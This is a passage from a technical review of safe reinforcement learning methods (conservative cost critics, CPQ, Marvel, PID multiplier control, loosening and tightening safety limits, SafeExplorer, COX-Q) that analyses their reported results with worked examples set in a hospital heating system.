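The threshold for rejecting an action is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V_C)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a permitted rate of 3 per cent and a measured rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the measured rate rises above 3 per cent, the threshold becomes negative and every action is rejected.

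In practice, the method draws 100 actions and runs the one with the lowest estimated danger, even if that estimate is above the threshold. It therefore always acts and has no fallback, such as returning a hospital to its old controller. Picking the lowest of 100 estimates also favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates, which counteracts the pessimism. Suppose every action has a true failure probability of 5 per cent and the critic's errors are spread evenly between minus 3 and plus 3 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be close to 2 per cent, so the chosen action will look safer than it is. The deliberate overestimate has to be large enough to offset this.

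The method also limits each policy update by keeping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies at or below $\delta$. Within that limit, it maximises reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times the overestimated danger. If an update exceeds the limit, the method tries smaller steps, and it keeps the old policy if none of them meets the limit. The method measures the failure rate under the old policy, so that rate is a useful guide only to policies that behave similarly.

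These steps lead to a bound on the new policy's probability of failure, which holds with high probability after each update:

$$V_C^{\text{new}}\;\le\;\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_C-\Delta\Big).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error in the measured failure rate and shrinks with more data, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra danger of the policy's actions. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in danger that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. The overestimate therefore allows the policy to change more.

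The required $\Delta$ can be large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the first term in the bracket is about 14 times $\epsilon_C$, and the factor in front multiplies the whole bracket by 100. Even if $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.01, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, unless $\Delta$ is at least 0.13. Smaller updates reduce the required $\Delta$ but slow learning. The proof also assumes that the critic overestimates danger, which a neural network may fail to do until it has been trained on enough failures.

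Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: two in which a vehicle had to avoid traps, two in which a robot arm pushed a block, and one in which a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. With a permitted failure probability of 3 per cent, the method reduced the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning.

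Quite a few failures occurred even when the permitted probability of failure was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's large errors early in training. The failure rate fell below the specified limits after about 500 episodes, which would take about 16 months in a hospital with one episode a day. The main experiments started without a log, so they test the critic when it is least accurate.

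A log of past data may help when a cost critic has had little training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains its critic offline, and stopping that training after a fifth of the usual steps increased violations only slightly. A briefly trained critic can still draw on examples of harm from the whole log, whereas a live learner has few examples at first. The offline and live methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the log.

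### A separate policy for avoiding failure

Pretraining can also produce a whole policy for staying safe. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert train a safety policy to return the system to a safe region. They then freeze it and train a second policy to explore and pursue goals. Their pretraining uses a simulator that can start from any state, whereas Recovery RL, a method tested on a physical robot, pretrains its recovery policy on recorded data.

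A switching rule decides which policy acts. In the version for a cart that balances a pole, critics predict how many steps the safety policy would need to reach the safe region. The rule averages the worst 10 per cent of these predictions and hands control to the safety policy if the average exceeds 70 steps. It returns control to the exploring policy when the average for that policy's action falls below 30. The gap between these thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth around a single value. A second set of critics predicts how close the system will come to failure, and the rule treats the risk as maximal if that margin is too small.

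Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three exploration runs of 500,000 steps. Exploration caused no mistakes in any of the three runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst one. The policies differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, so a successful run with one is weak evidence that another will do as well.

All the mistakes on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control, because the rule had switched too late. Just before a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed sharply, which suggests that pretraining had rarely covered those states and actions. Averaging the worst predicted outcomes doesn't help if the critics have never learned how bad the outcomes can be.

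Setting both thresholds to 30 steps eliminated mistakes in all 12 runs, but the cart reached very few of its goals. With thresholds of 70 and 30 steps, it reached about 70 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary learner that ignored safety. On a simulated drone, equal thresholds were safer than unequal ones, so thresholds that work well for one system may not suit another.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

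For policies trained entirely on records, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CPQ, which makes unfamiliar actions look too costly to use. It first trains a model of the recorded behaviour. When the policy proposes an action that this model flags as out-of-distribution, training raises the action's estimated cost above the cost limit $l$. The cost critic $Q_c$ minimises

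$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-(c+\gamma\,\bar Q_c(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\nu$ produces only the flagged actions. The weight $\alpha$ stops growing once their estimated cost exceeds 1.5 times the limit.

Conservative Safety Critics has no such filter, so it can also penalise familiar actions. Suppose the log of a hospital controller uses two valve settings equally often and the new policy always chooses one of them. The reversed penalty then raises the estimated danger of that setting and lowers that of the other. CPQ would change neither estimate, provided the model classifies both settings as familiar. Xu and colleagues found that the model sometimes fails to classify familiar actions correctly, which made some policies more cautious than the limit required.

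CPQ's policy maximises estimated reward only over actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. Any other action counts as worth zero, rather than having its cost subtracted from its reward. The reward critic uses the same rule when it estimates what will follow a recorded step, so pessimism about cost also lowers the estimated reward.

Xu and colleagues call the resulting cost critic "distorted" because it overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, and sometimes of familiar ones near the edge of the data. In early experiments, they used it with a Lagrange multiplier, so that the policy maximised $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$. This did not work well, although it is a standard way to train a policy online.

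### Carrying the critics into live learning

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) started online learning from a CPQ policy and its critics, using SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. In the BallCircle simulation, a ball earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone. The pretrained policy had a reward of 166.0 and a cost of 11.0, against a limit of 20. After 100 updates of direct fine-tuning, its cost had fallen to zero because it was doing less of the task, and its reward had fallen to 54.7.

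Chen and colleagues attribute this to the cost critic. Most recorded steps had no cost, so the critic estimated very low costs for familiar actions, while CPQ had raised its estimates for unfamiliar ones. The policy therefore stayed near the recorded behaviour and left most of its cost allowance unused.

Their remedy, Value Pre-Alignment, re-estimates both critics on the log before live learning begins. It keeps the pretrained policy $\pi_0$ fixed and drops the penalty on unfamiliar actions. The new target for the reward critic is

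$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_0(a'|s')\big],$$

and the target for the cost critic has the same form, with cost in place of reward and a smaller $\alpha$. The logarithm raises both estimates where the policy is undecided between actions, which encourages exploration but also makes those actions look more costly.

To check the result, Chen and colleagues ranked actions by the critics' estimates and by the returns and costs measured in simulation. The rank correlation between the two ranges from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). For state–action pairs from the BallCircle log, re-estimation raised the correlation from −0.39 to 0.83 for reward and from 0.17 to 0.83 for cost. From random starting points, which may be unfamiliar, the cost correlation reached only 0.36. In CarRun, a driving task, the cost correlation reached 0.49 on recorded pairs and 0.13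 from random starting points.

The theory points to the same weakness. After $K$ rounds of re-estimation, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\tilde\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^K\times(\text{initial error}),$$

where $\tilde\epsilon$ covers the errors from limited data and an imperfect network. With $\gamma=0.99$, 500 rounds reduce the initial error to less than 1 per cent of its size. The first term remains, and $C$ grows when the pretrained policy does things that the log rarely contains. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise warns that estimating a policy's value from records is typically unstable and that errors can build up when training repeats it at each multiplier update. Marvel, the method that Chen and colleagues built from these parts, re-estimates the critics only before live learning, which avoids repeating the procedure but not the errors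 of the first use.

Re-estimating each critic separately casts doubt on the explanation that the cost critic caused the over-caution. These are the final results in BallCircle, without the logarithm term:

| Critics re-estimated on the log | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic only | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7 | 11.2 |
| Both | 511.3 | 16.9 |

Correcting only the cost critic left the policy far below its pretrained reward of 166.0, while correcting only the reward critic more than doubled it. If the multiplier started at zero, as an appendix indicates, it should have stayed there while the cost was below the limit, so the cost critic would have had almost no direct influence on the policy. High cost estimates more likely affected the policy through the reward critic, which CPQ had trained to count actions with high estimated costs as worthless. The reward critic's ranking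 of recorded actions was closer to the reverse of the true order than to the true order.

Correcting the reward critic alone isn't a safe solution, however. In CarRun, it led to a sharp rise in cost beyond the limit.

### Setting the weight on cost

Once live learning begins, the multiplier $\lambda$ determines how much the cost critic matters. The usual update is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,(C_t-d)\big),$$

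where $C_t$ is the policy's cost per episode, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Offline training doesn't provide a reliable starting value. CPQ uses no multiplier on cost when it updates its policy. BEAR-Lagrangian, another offline method, does, and its multiplier in BallCircle ended at about 1,500. Live learning with SAC needed about 0.65.

Suppose one action has an expected reward of 60 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 100 and a cost of 18. Both costs are within the limit of 20.

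| Multiplier | Score of the first action | Score of the second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 60 − 1.3 = 58.7 | 100 − 11.7 = 88.3 | Second |
| 1,500 | 60 − 3,000 = −2,940 | 100 − 27,000 = −26,900 | First |

If the multiplier starts at its offline value of 1,500, even a small difference in cost outweighs any plausible difference in reward, and the ordinary update would correct this very slowly. At the learning rate of 0.0001 that Chen and colleagues list, a policy with zero cost lowers the multiplier by 0.002 per update, so reaching 0.65 would take about 750,000 updates. If the multiplier starts at zero instead, a policy with a cost of 100 would need about 80 updates to raise it to 0.65, and would exceed the cost limit throughout.

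BEAR-Lagrangian's high value may result from a conflict between its two constraints, one on cost and the other on distance from the recorded behaviour. Each constraint has its own multiplier. Xu and colleagues found that the multipliers rose alternately, because satisfying one constraint could violate the other if the log contained unsafe behaviour. As both multipliers grew, reward had less influence on the policy.

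Even with a good starting value, the ordinary multiplier update tends to overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier rises as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. It then pushes cost too low and falls only slowly, after which cost can rise above the limit again.

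Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to rising cost. Chen and colleagues use the form

$$\lambda_t=\max\big(0,\;K_p\,\tilde e_t+I_t+K_d\,D_t\big),$$

where $\tilde e_t$ is a smoothed measure of cost minus the limit, $I_t$ is the integral term and $D_t$ is the recent rise in smoothed cost, or zero if cost is falling. Suppose the limit is 20, cost jumps from 20 to 60, and the three gains are 0.01 for the proportional term, 0.001 for the integral term and 0.01 for the derivative term. Without smoothing, the integral term adds 0.04 to the multiplier, while the other two add 0.4 each. When cost returns to 20, those two terms disappear at once.

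Marvel's adaptive version changes the gains during training. The proportional and integral gains grow by 3.75 per cent per update when cost averages 80 and shrink by 5 per cent when it averages 10. The derivative gain grows when cost fluctuates and never shrinks. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for every task. With fixed gains, cost fluctuated more and often went well above the limit, even when average cost was close to the limit. With re-estimation and the ordinary update, cost took much longer to fall.

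A good starting value for the multiplier did not make up for bad critics. Chen and colleagues also started the ordinary update from a value they had found by trial and left the critics as CPQ had trained them. The results were better than when the multiplier started at zero, but still much worse than Marvel's.

### Direct fine-tuning and Marvel compared

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks with five random seeds, a cost limit of 20 per episode and three live episodes per update. They gave detailed figures for six tasks with CPQ pretraining, and for two of these with BEAR-Lagrangian as well. The table shows reward and cost at the first reported checkpoint, after 800 updates for AntCircle and HalfCheetah and 100 for the others. Costs above the limit are in bold.

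| Task and pretraining | Pretrained policy | Direct fine-tuning | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, CPQ | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 580.3 / 19.2 |
| BallRun, CPQ | 262.0 / 3.0 | 346.3 / **22.1** | 276.0 / 5.8 |
| CarCircle, CPQ | 265.0 / 14.0 | 73.2 / **71.1** | 330.6 / 18.8 |
| CarRun, CPQ | 544.0 / **72.0** | 383.9 / **64.4** | 537.9 / 17.0 |
| AntCircle, CPQ | 4.0 / **39.0** | 1.1 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
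| HalfCheetah, CPQ | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1695.9 / **180.5** | 1343.6 / 19.2 |
| BallCircle, BEAR-Lagrangian | 394.0 / 19.0 | 174.5 / **101.9** | 621.1 / 19.2 |
| CarRun, BEAR-Lagrangian | 270.0 / 17.0 | 398.7 / **38.1** | 410.3 / **60.0** |

The over-caution that Chen and colleagues emphasise occurs in BallCircle but isn't the general pattern. Direct fine-tuning exceeded the cost limit in four of the six tasks with CPQ pretraining and in both tasks with BEAR-Lagrangian. In HalfCheetah, a running task, reward rose fifteenfold while cost reached nine times the limit. In CarCircle, the policy lost most of its reward and its cost rose about fivefold. Two of the CPQ policies were already over the limit before online learning began, so pessimism hadn't reliably made even the pretrained policies safe.

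Marvel did much better overall. With CPQ pretraining, its cost was within the limit at both reported checkpoints in all six tasks, and its rewards were much higher than those of direct fine-tuning in most of them. In CarRun, it mainly reduced cost, from 72 to 17, with almost no loss of reward. SO2, which updates value estimates more often, did better in BallRun at the first checkpoint, with a reward of 338.6 and a cost of 19.9.

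Other ways of using the pretrained policy or the log often failed to control cost. After 100 updates in BallCircle, Jump-Start RL and policy expansion had costs of 137.5 and 119.7, with almost no reward. Adding the log to the live training data also raised cost well above the limit. Cal-QL, whose calibration applies to reward, did reasonably well but worse than Marvel overall.

It is unclear how much each component contributes to Marvel's lead over direct fine-tuning, because the main text states that every baseline used adaptive multiplier control, but an appendix states that direct fine-tuning didn't. In a separate test, adaptive control without re-estimation performed much like direct fine-tuning, which suggests that re-estimation was essential.

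The checkpoints also leave out the period that matters most for safe exploration. A hundred updates take 300 episodes, or 300 days in a hospital with one episode a day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cost can spike at the start of fine-tuning before the controller brings it down. They also found that the re-estimated critics tend to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which they consider useful because it encourages exploration. Marvel came close to its best performance within 20 updates in BallCircle and CarCircle, but those 60 episodes would still take two months in the same hospital.

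A policy can also have low cost because it barely performs its task. In AntCircle, Marvel's final reward was 5.6. A larger model trained offline had reached a reward of 221.6, but with a cost of 54.7. In AntRun, which uses the same four-legged robot, Marvel did not significantly improve either reward or cost.

### When pessimism about cost leads to caution

A high cost estimate makes a policy cautious only if the rule for choosing actions gives that estimate enough weight. Suppose the second action in the earlier example is unfamiliar, and CPQ has raised its estimated cost from 18 to 30. CPQ's own rule values the action at zero because its cost is over the limit, so the policy takes the first action. With a multiplier of 0.65 instead, the second action still scores 80.5, compared with 58.7 for the first. The multiplier would have to exceed 1.43 to change the choice. If it is zero, the pessimistic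 cost estimate has no direct effect.

This may explain HalfCheetah, where the policy found large rewards before the cost penalty grew enough to restrain it. It also fits BallCircle, where the multiplier was probably near zero but the policy was still cautious because CPQ had already built its pessimism into the reward critic. The same cost critic can therefore lead to either result, depending on which actions the reward critic rates highly and how quickly the multiplier responds.

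A pessimistic critic also has to distinguish between actions. If it overstates the cost of every action by 10, a rule that subtracts a multiple of cost makes the same choice as before, but a rule with a fixed threshold may reject every action. Conservative Safety Critics then runs the action with the lowest estimated cost, so its protection depends on whether the critic ranks the actions correctly.

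The penalty lasts only if online training keeps it. Conservative Safety Critics keeps overestimating danger as it learns, whereas SAC with a multiplier trains its cost critic without any penalty. Marvel removes the penalty even earlier, which could be a serious loss if the log never recorded the danger. In the hospital, CPQ would probably give a high cost to shutting off the water to the coils in freezing weather, only because that action is unfamiliar. Re-estimation on the same log would remove that penalty without adding any example of a burst coil.

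## Simulation experiments on safety limits that change during training

Marvel kept its cost limit at 20 per episode throughout online learning. Other researchers change the limit during training, but they disagree about whether to loosen or tighten it. Starting with a strict limit and loosening it later keeps costs low while the policy has had the least training. Starting with a loose limit and tightening it later lets the policy learn the task before it has to do it safely.

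### Starting strict

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) proposed Simmer, a method that loosens the safety limit during training. They had noticed that a lower limit usually led to a smaller burst of safety cost early in training. They hypothesized that a learner quickly finds out which actions are extremely unsafe, so it can learn this under a strict limit and do less harm.

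Simmer also gives the policy an extra input, the allowance $z$ that remains in the current episode. It starts at the cost limit and changes after each step:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c},\qquad z_0=d.$$

Without discounting, $z$ is the limit minus the cost so far. Suppose a hospital allows 2 ward-hours outside the temperature range per day. A policy that has used 1.8 of them by 8 p.m. should be more careful than if it had used 0.2, even if the ward temperatures are the same in both cases. A policy without $z$ as an input can't distinguish the two cases.

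The simplest schedule raises the limit in fixed steps, while two other methods adapt it during training. In PI Simmer, engineers draw up a schedule in advance, and a controller lowers the limit when measured cost is above the schedule and raises it when cost is below. Q Simmer learns by trial and error whether to raise, keep or lower the limit. Sootla and colleagues tested both adaptive methods on a pendulum that had to swing upright while limiting the cost it incurred in a forbidden range of angles. Both greatly reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, but each began with a burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues consider this unavoidable unless the designers know more about the environment in advance.

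The experiments with fixed steps used six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems with hazards. Simmer raised the limit from 10 to 15, 20 and then 25, while the comparison method kept it at 25. Both methods used PID control of the Lagrange multiplier. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the constant limit first and Simmer second.

| Task | Final return | Final cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 steps, whole of training |
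|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 26.2 / 25.2 | 25.6 / 24.6 | 25.1 / **17.7** |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.5 / 10.4 | 24.0 / 24.4 | 25.6 / **18.3** |
| Point robot, push a box | 10.5 / 10.3 | 23.6 / 25.9 | 22.8 / **17.7** |
| Car, reach a goal | 27.5 / 24.0 | 22.7 / 25.3 | 25.5 / **17.8** |
| Car, press buttons | 1.1 / 1.9 | 25.0 / 26.0 | 25.5 / **18.1** |
| Car, push a box | 6.7 / 8.0 | 19.4 / 17.6 | 20.1 / **14.4** |

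At the end of training, the two methods were about equally safe. Over the whole of training, Simmer's cost was 22 to 30 per cent lower. The lower limits alone could account for this. The limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5, which is 30 per cent below the final limit, and Safety Gym episodes normally last 1,000 steps. The results therefore show that the learner roughly kept to each limit while it applied, but not that strict early training made the policy safer once the limit reached 25. Simmer also had the remaining allowance as an input and the comparison method did not, so the experiment doesn't isolate the schedule's effect.

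In the pendulum task with a limit on average cost, adding that input to a standard Lagrangian method almost eliminated violations, even without a schedule.

Simmer needs more data because it effectively learns a series of policies, one for each limit. It also assumes that the learner can do the task under every limit in the schedule. In the Safety Gym tests, each limit applied for 200 rounds of 53,248 steps each. A hospital making 96 decisions a day would take about 300 years to complete that many steps.

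### Starting loose

*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a strict safety limit from the start of training can trap the learner in a poor solution. In the paper's illustration, a robot that tries to avoid obstacles too early settles on a long detour. If it first ignores them, it finds the direct route and can then learn to avoid collisions along it.

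Their method, ESB-CPO, builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which chooses each update so that the new policy's predicted cost stays within the limit. ESB-CPO changes how the prediction counts actions that lead to a state $s$ in which the episode has already exceeded its limit. It adds to their estimated cost

$$\frac{\alpha\,(1-\beta(s))}{1-\alpha}\,V_C(s),$$

where $V_C(s)$ is the expected future cost from that state. The factor $\beta$ is 1 while the episode is within its limit, which makes the term zero, and falls towards 0 as the excess grows.

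Raising an action's cost estimate usually loosens the safety constraint here. When an update makes that action less likely, the method counts a larger reduction in estimated cost, which allows the update to make riskier changes elsewhere. If an update makes the action more likely, the constraint becomes tighter.

The factor $\alpha$ starts just below 1 and falls towards 0 during training. For an episode whose cost is 50 per cent over the limit, the added allowance is about 4.2 times the expected future cost when $\alpha$ is 0.9, 0.46 times when it is 0.5, and 0.05 times when it is 0.1. The allowance therefore shrinks quickly at first. In the two tasks where Xu and colleagues plotted it, the allowance began much larger than the cost limit and ended close to zero.

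The experiments tested ESB-CPO on four simulated tasks: a four-legged robot walking to a goal, a car pushing a box, a ball reaching a series of goals, and a drone flying in a circle without leaving a safe region. ESB-CPO's final return was at least as good as that of the best safe method in the comparison, and its final cost was within the limit or very close to it. On the drone task, its return and cost were both high early in training, close to those of a learner that ignored safety, and its cost then fell gradually to the limit.

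The best evidence for starting with a loose safety limit comes from the four-legged robot experiment. Xu and colleagues set the limit near the average cost of the learner that ignored safety, so it should hardly have mattered. ESB-CPO earned a similar return to that learner, but some of the other safe methods did much worse. A constraint can apparently hold back learning even when the finished policy would satisfy it easily.

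Xu and colleagues plot cost over the course of training but don't report a total. In tests that removed parts of their method, the full version had a slightly higher cost than ordinary CPO but a much higher return.

### The cost each schedule permits

The two papers use different tasks, limits and learning algorithms, so their results don't show which schedule does less harm. In an example to illustrate the choice between schedules, training has ten stages of one episode each, and the limit changes by 2 between stages, ending at 20.

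| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | **110** |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | **200** |
| Tightening | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 | **290** |

Inspecting only the final policy does not distinguish the three schedules. Over the whole of training, tightening the limit permits 2.6 times as much cost as loosening it. Tightening also permits 90 units of cost above the final limit, while the other two schedules permit none above it.

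Loosening loses its advantage if strict limits slow learning enough. If the loosening schedule needs nine more episodes at a limit of 20 to reach the same return, its total also comes to 290. Those episodes would still be within the final limit, which matters if harm comes only from exceeding it.

Actual costs can also exceed what a schedule permits. If an untrained policy incurs a cost of 60 in the first episode regardless of its limit, the total becomes 168 under the loosening schedule and 312 under the tightening schedule. The loosening schedule then loses most of its first-stage protection.

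### Widening the region where the learner acts

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) also loosens a restriction during training, but it restricts when the learner has control rather than limiting cost. The learner controls a walking robot only while the robot's height and tilt are within a set distance of its normal upright pose. Outside that region, a separate recovery policy takes over and tries to bring the robot back. The region starts small and grows. In a hospital, the learner might at first control the heating only while every ward was within half a degree of its target, and later within two degrees.

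The experiments compared four ways of setting the region's size for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each method was run ten times with different random seeds, for 8 million steps per run. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which measure how much the runs differed.

| Size of the region | Falls during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at a steady rate | 1,058 ± 934 | 2,938 ± 268 |
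| Grows quickly at first, then slowly | 1,120 ± 752 | 3,055 ± 346 |
| Grows in four jumps | 5,796 ± 2,282 | 1,601 ± 464 |
| Widest from the start | 30,305 ± 6,863 | 305 ± 85 |

The first two rows differ by only 62 falls, far too few to be meaningful given how much runs vary. Steady growth and four jumps differ by 4,738 falls, about six times the standard error of that difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A sudden jump probably exposes the learner to many unfamiliar states at once. If the same is true of cost limits, Simmer's steps of 5 may be a poor way to loosen them.

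For an engineer with one robot, the spread matters as much as the average. A count of falls can't go below zero, so a standard deviation of 934 around a mean of 1,058 suggests that a few runs had far more falls than the rest. Averages over ten runs also aren't very stable. Daneshmand and colleagues ran one configuration, with a slightly smaller maximum region, in two separate batches of ten, and the average was 866 falls in one batch and 423 in the other.

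Gradual growth did not always beat a fixed region. On Go1, a simulated robot dog, a region fixed at half the maximum size led to 390 falls, compared with 830 for steady growth, and the final rewards were similar. On Ant, a region fixed at a quarter of the maximum size led to only 4 falls, but the robot learned almost nothing useful. Finding the right fixed size would take trials, and a schedule can avoid some of that search.

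These counts leave out the falls that occurred in producing the recovery policy, which numbered 17,723 for Ant. In the main experiment, an ordinary learner with no recovery policy fell 37,600 times and SafeExplorer fell 866 times, a 43-fold reduction. If all of the recovery policy's falls are counted against one training run, the reduction is only twofold. Engineers could move those falls to a simulator or a protective rig and reuse the recovery policy in later runs.

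SafeExplorer's experiments also show that actual harm can far exceed a cost limit. Daneshmand and colleagues trained CPO on Go1 with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, but it settled at 0.96 falls per episode.

### Limiting each exploratory step

A learner can also keep its cost limit constant and change how far it explores. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) proposes COX-Q, a method that collects data with a slightly altered version of the policy it is training. COX-Q first chooses a direction in which to change the policy's action, then how far to change it.

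If predicted cost is within the limit, the direction is the one that most improves an optimistic estimate of reward. If predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q looks for a direction that, by its optimistic estimates, neither raises cost nor reduces reward. The length of the step along the chosen direction is

$$\eta^*=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if the step lowers predicted cost,}\\ \min\big(\eta,\;(d-\hat Q_C)/s\big) & \text{if it raises cost and } \hat Q_C\le d,\\ 0 & \text{if it raises cost and } \hat Q_C>d,\end{cases}$$

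where $\eta$ is the longest permitted step, $\hat Q_C$ is the predicted cost and $s$ is how fast that cost rises along the step. Suppose the limit is 20, the prediction is 17, cost rises by 2 per unit and the longest step is 5. COX-Q takes a step of 1.5, which brings the prediction to exactly 20. It also shortens the longest permitted step when recent average cost has been above the limit, and lengthens it when cost has been below.

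This control depends on the accuracy of the critics' predictions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is ineffective early in training, when the critics have seen little data. The results also depend on how often costs occur. In four tasks where a robot incurred a cost whenever it moved too fast, COX-Q kept training cost near or below the limit, especially in the middle and late phases. In five navigation tasks where costs were rare, the critics underestimated them at first and the learner exceeded its limit. Removing the exploration rule made little difference in the navigation tasks.

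A third experiment used simulated driving and counted unsafe events during and after training. Each method trained once in each of three traffic scenarios, then drove 2,000 test episodes in each. The table shows totals across the three scenarios.

| Method | Collisions and off-road events during training | Collisions in 6,000 test episodes | Test episodes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL, which uses cautious cost estimates | **3,958** | 245 | 19 |
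| COX-Q | 4,582 | **132** | **5** |
| Optimistic exploration without the bound on cost | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |

COX-Q would do better than CAL in a test of the finished policies, but CAL did less harm during training. The bound on exploration cut unsafe events by more than half compared with the similar method that lacked it. There was only one run per scenario, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The training counts leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the critics were least reliable. Li and colleagues also switched off the adjustment of the longest step, because the limit was so close to zero that the adjustment would have stopped exploration.

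### Starting from a pretrained policy

None of these four studies began with a task policy trained on logged data. SafeExplorer came closest because its recovery policy was already trained, but its learner started from scratch.

Offline training weakens the case for starting with a loose limit. Xu and colleagues want to give an untrained learner room to discover how to do the task, but a good pretrained policy can already do it and may also meet a strict limit. In the BallCircle task, the pretrained CPQ policy had a cost of 11, against a limit of 20. An initial limit of 38 would permit more harm without an obvious need. The limit could instead start at 11 and rise by 1 per stage, which would permit a total cost of 155 over ten stages.

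Setting the starting limit far below the pretrained policy's cost could also be a mistake. With a limit of 2, the policy would first have to cut its cost from 11, and might do so by leaving part of the task undone. Engineers therefore need to measure the pretrained policy's cost before choosing a starting limit.

Some pretrained policies exceed the final limit from the beginning, as the CPQ policy for CarRun did. Enforcing that limit immediately might destroy useful behaviour. Starting with a limit equal to the policy's own cost and gradually tightening it could preserve more of that behaviour, but would allow many harmful episodes. Marvel avoided those episodes in CarRun, where it met a constant limit with almost no loss of reward.

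The log could also help with the poor initial knowledge of danger that weakens both Simmer and COX-Q. Recorded costs are enough to calculate the remaining allowance at every logged step for any starting limit, so offline training could include the allowance as an input. A stricter limit gives no warning of a danger missing from the log, such as a frozen coil, but a region that engineers define from their own knowledge, as in SafeExplorer, can help.

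To compare the schedules, researchers could give three learners the same pretrained policy, critics and log, and the same final limit of 20. The first learner's limit would loosen from the policy's measured cost, the second's would tighten from a higher value, and the third's would stay at 20. A fourth learner should have a constant limit equal to the loosening schedule's average, which is 15.5 in the BallCircle example. Without this fourth learner, a lower total cost under the loosening schedule might reflect only its lower average limit, as may have happened in Simmer's Safety Gym tests.

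The comparison would need pretrained policies with costs above and below the final limit, and enough seeds to give reliable results despite variation as large as that on Ant. It should report total cost, total cost above 20, the worst episode and the return after equal numbers of live episodes, counting from the first. None of the four studies includes such a comparison. The results would favour loosening the limit if it reached the same return as the constant limit of 15.5 with less total harm. They would favour tightening only if it reached a return that the stricter schedules could not match even with extra episodes.

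## Studies of choosing a policy with few live tests

Most of the experiments described so far began with a policy that researchers had already chosen. In practice, engineers try several offline algorithms and settings, and even a new random seed can change the resulting policy. They then have to decide which of these candidates to run.

### Ranking candidates from the log

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a policy's performance from data that another policy produced. One method is importance weighting, which underlies the high-confidence lower bounds of Thomas and colleagues. Another is fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a new critic on the log for one fixed candidate, much as Marvel re-estimates its critics before live learning. The candidate's score is the critic's average estimate at the start of an episode.

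These scores have the same weakness as offline training. They are least reliable for the candidates that differ most from the behaviour policy, and picking the highest score favours overestimates.

In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 16 candidate policies on each of 16 logs from simulated walking robots. On their scale, a random policy scores 0, and 100 is the best result that any candidate could have reached with fine-tuning. The candidate with the highest off-policy estimate scored 31 on average, compared with 79 for the best candidate. The estimates often correlated with true performance, but not closely enough to identify the best policy.

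### How the result depends on the number of tests

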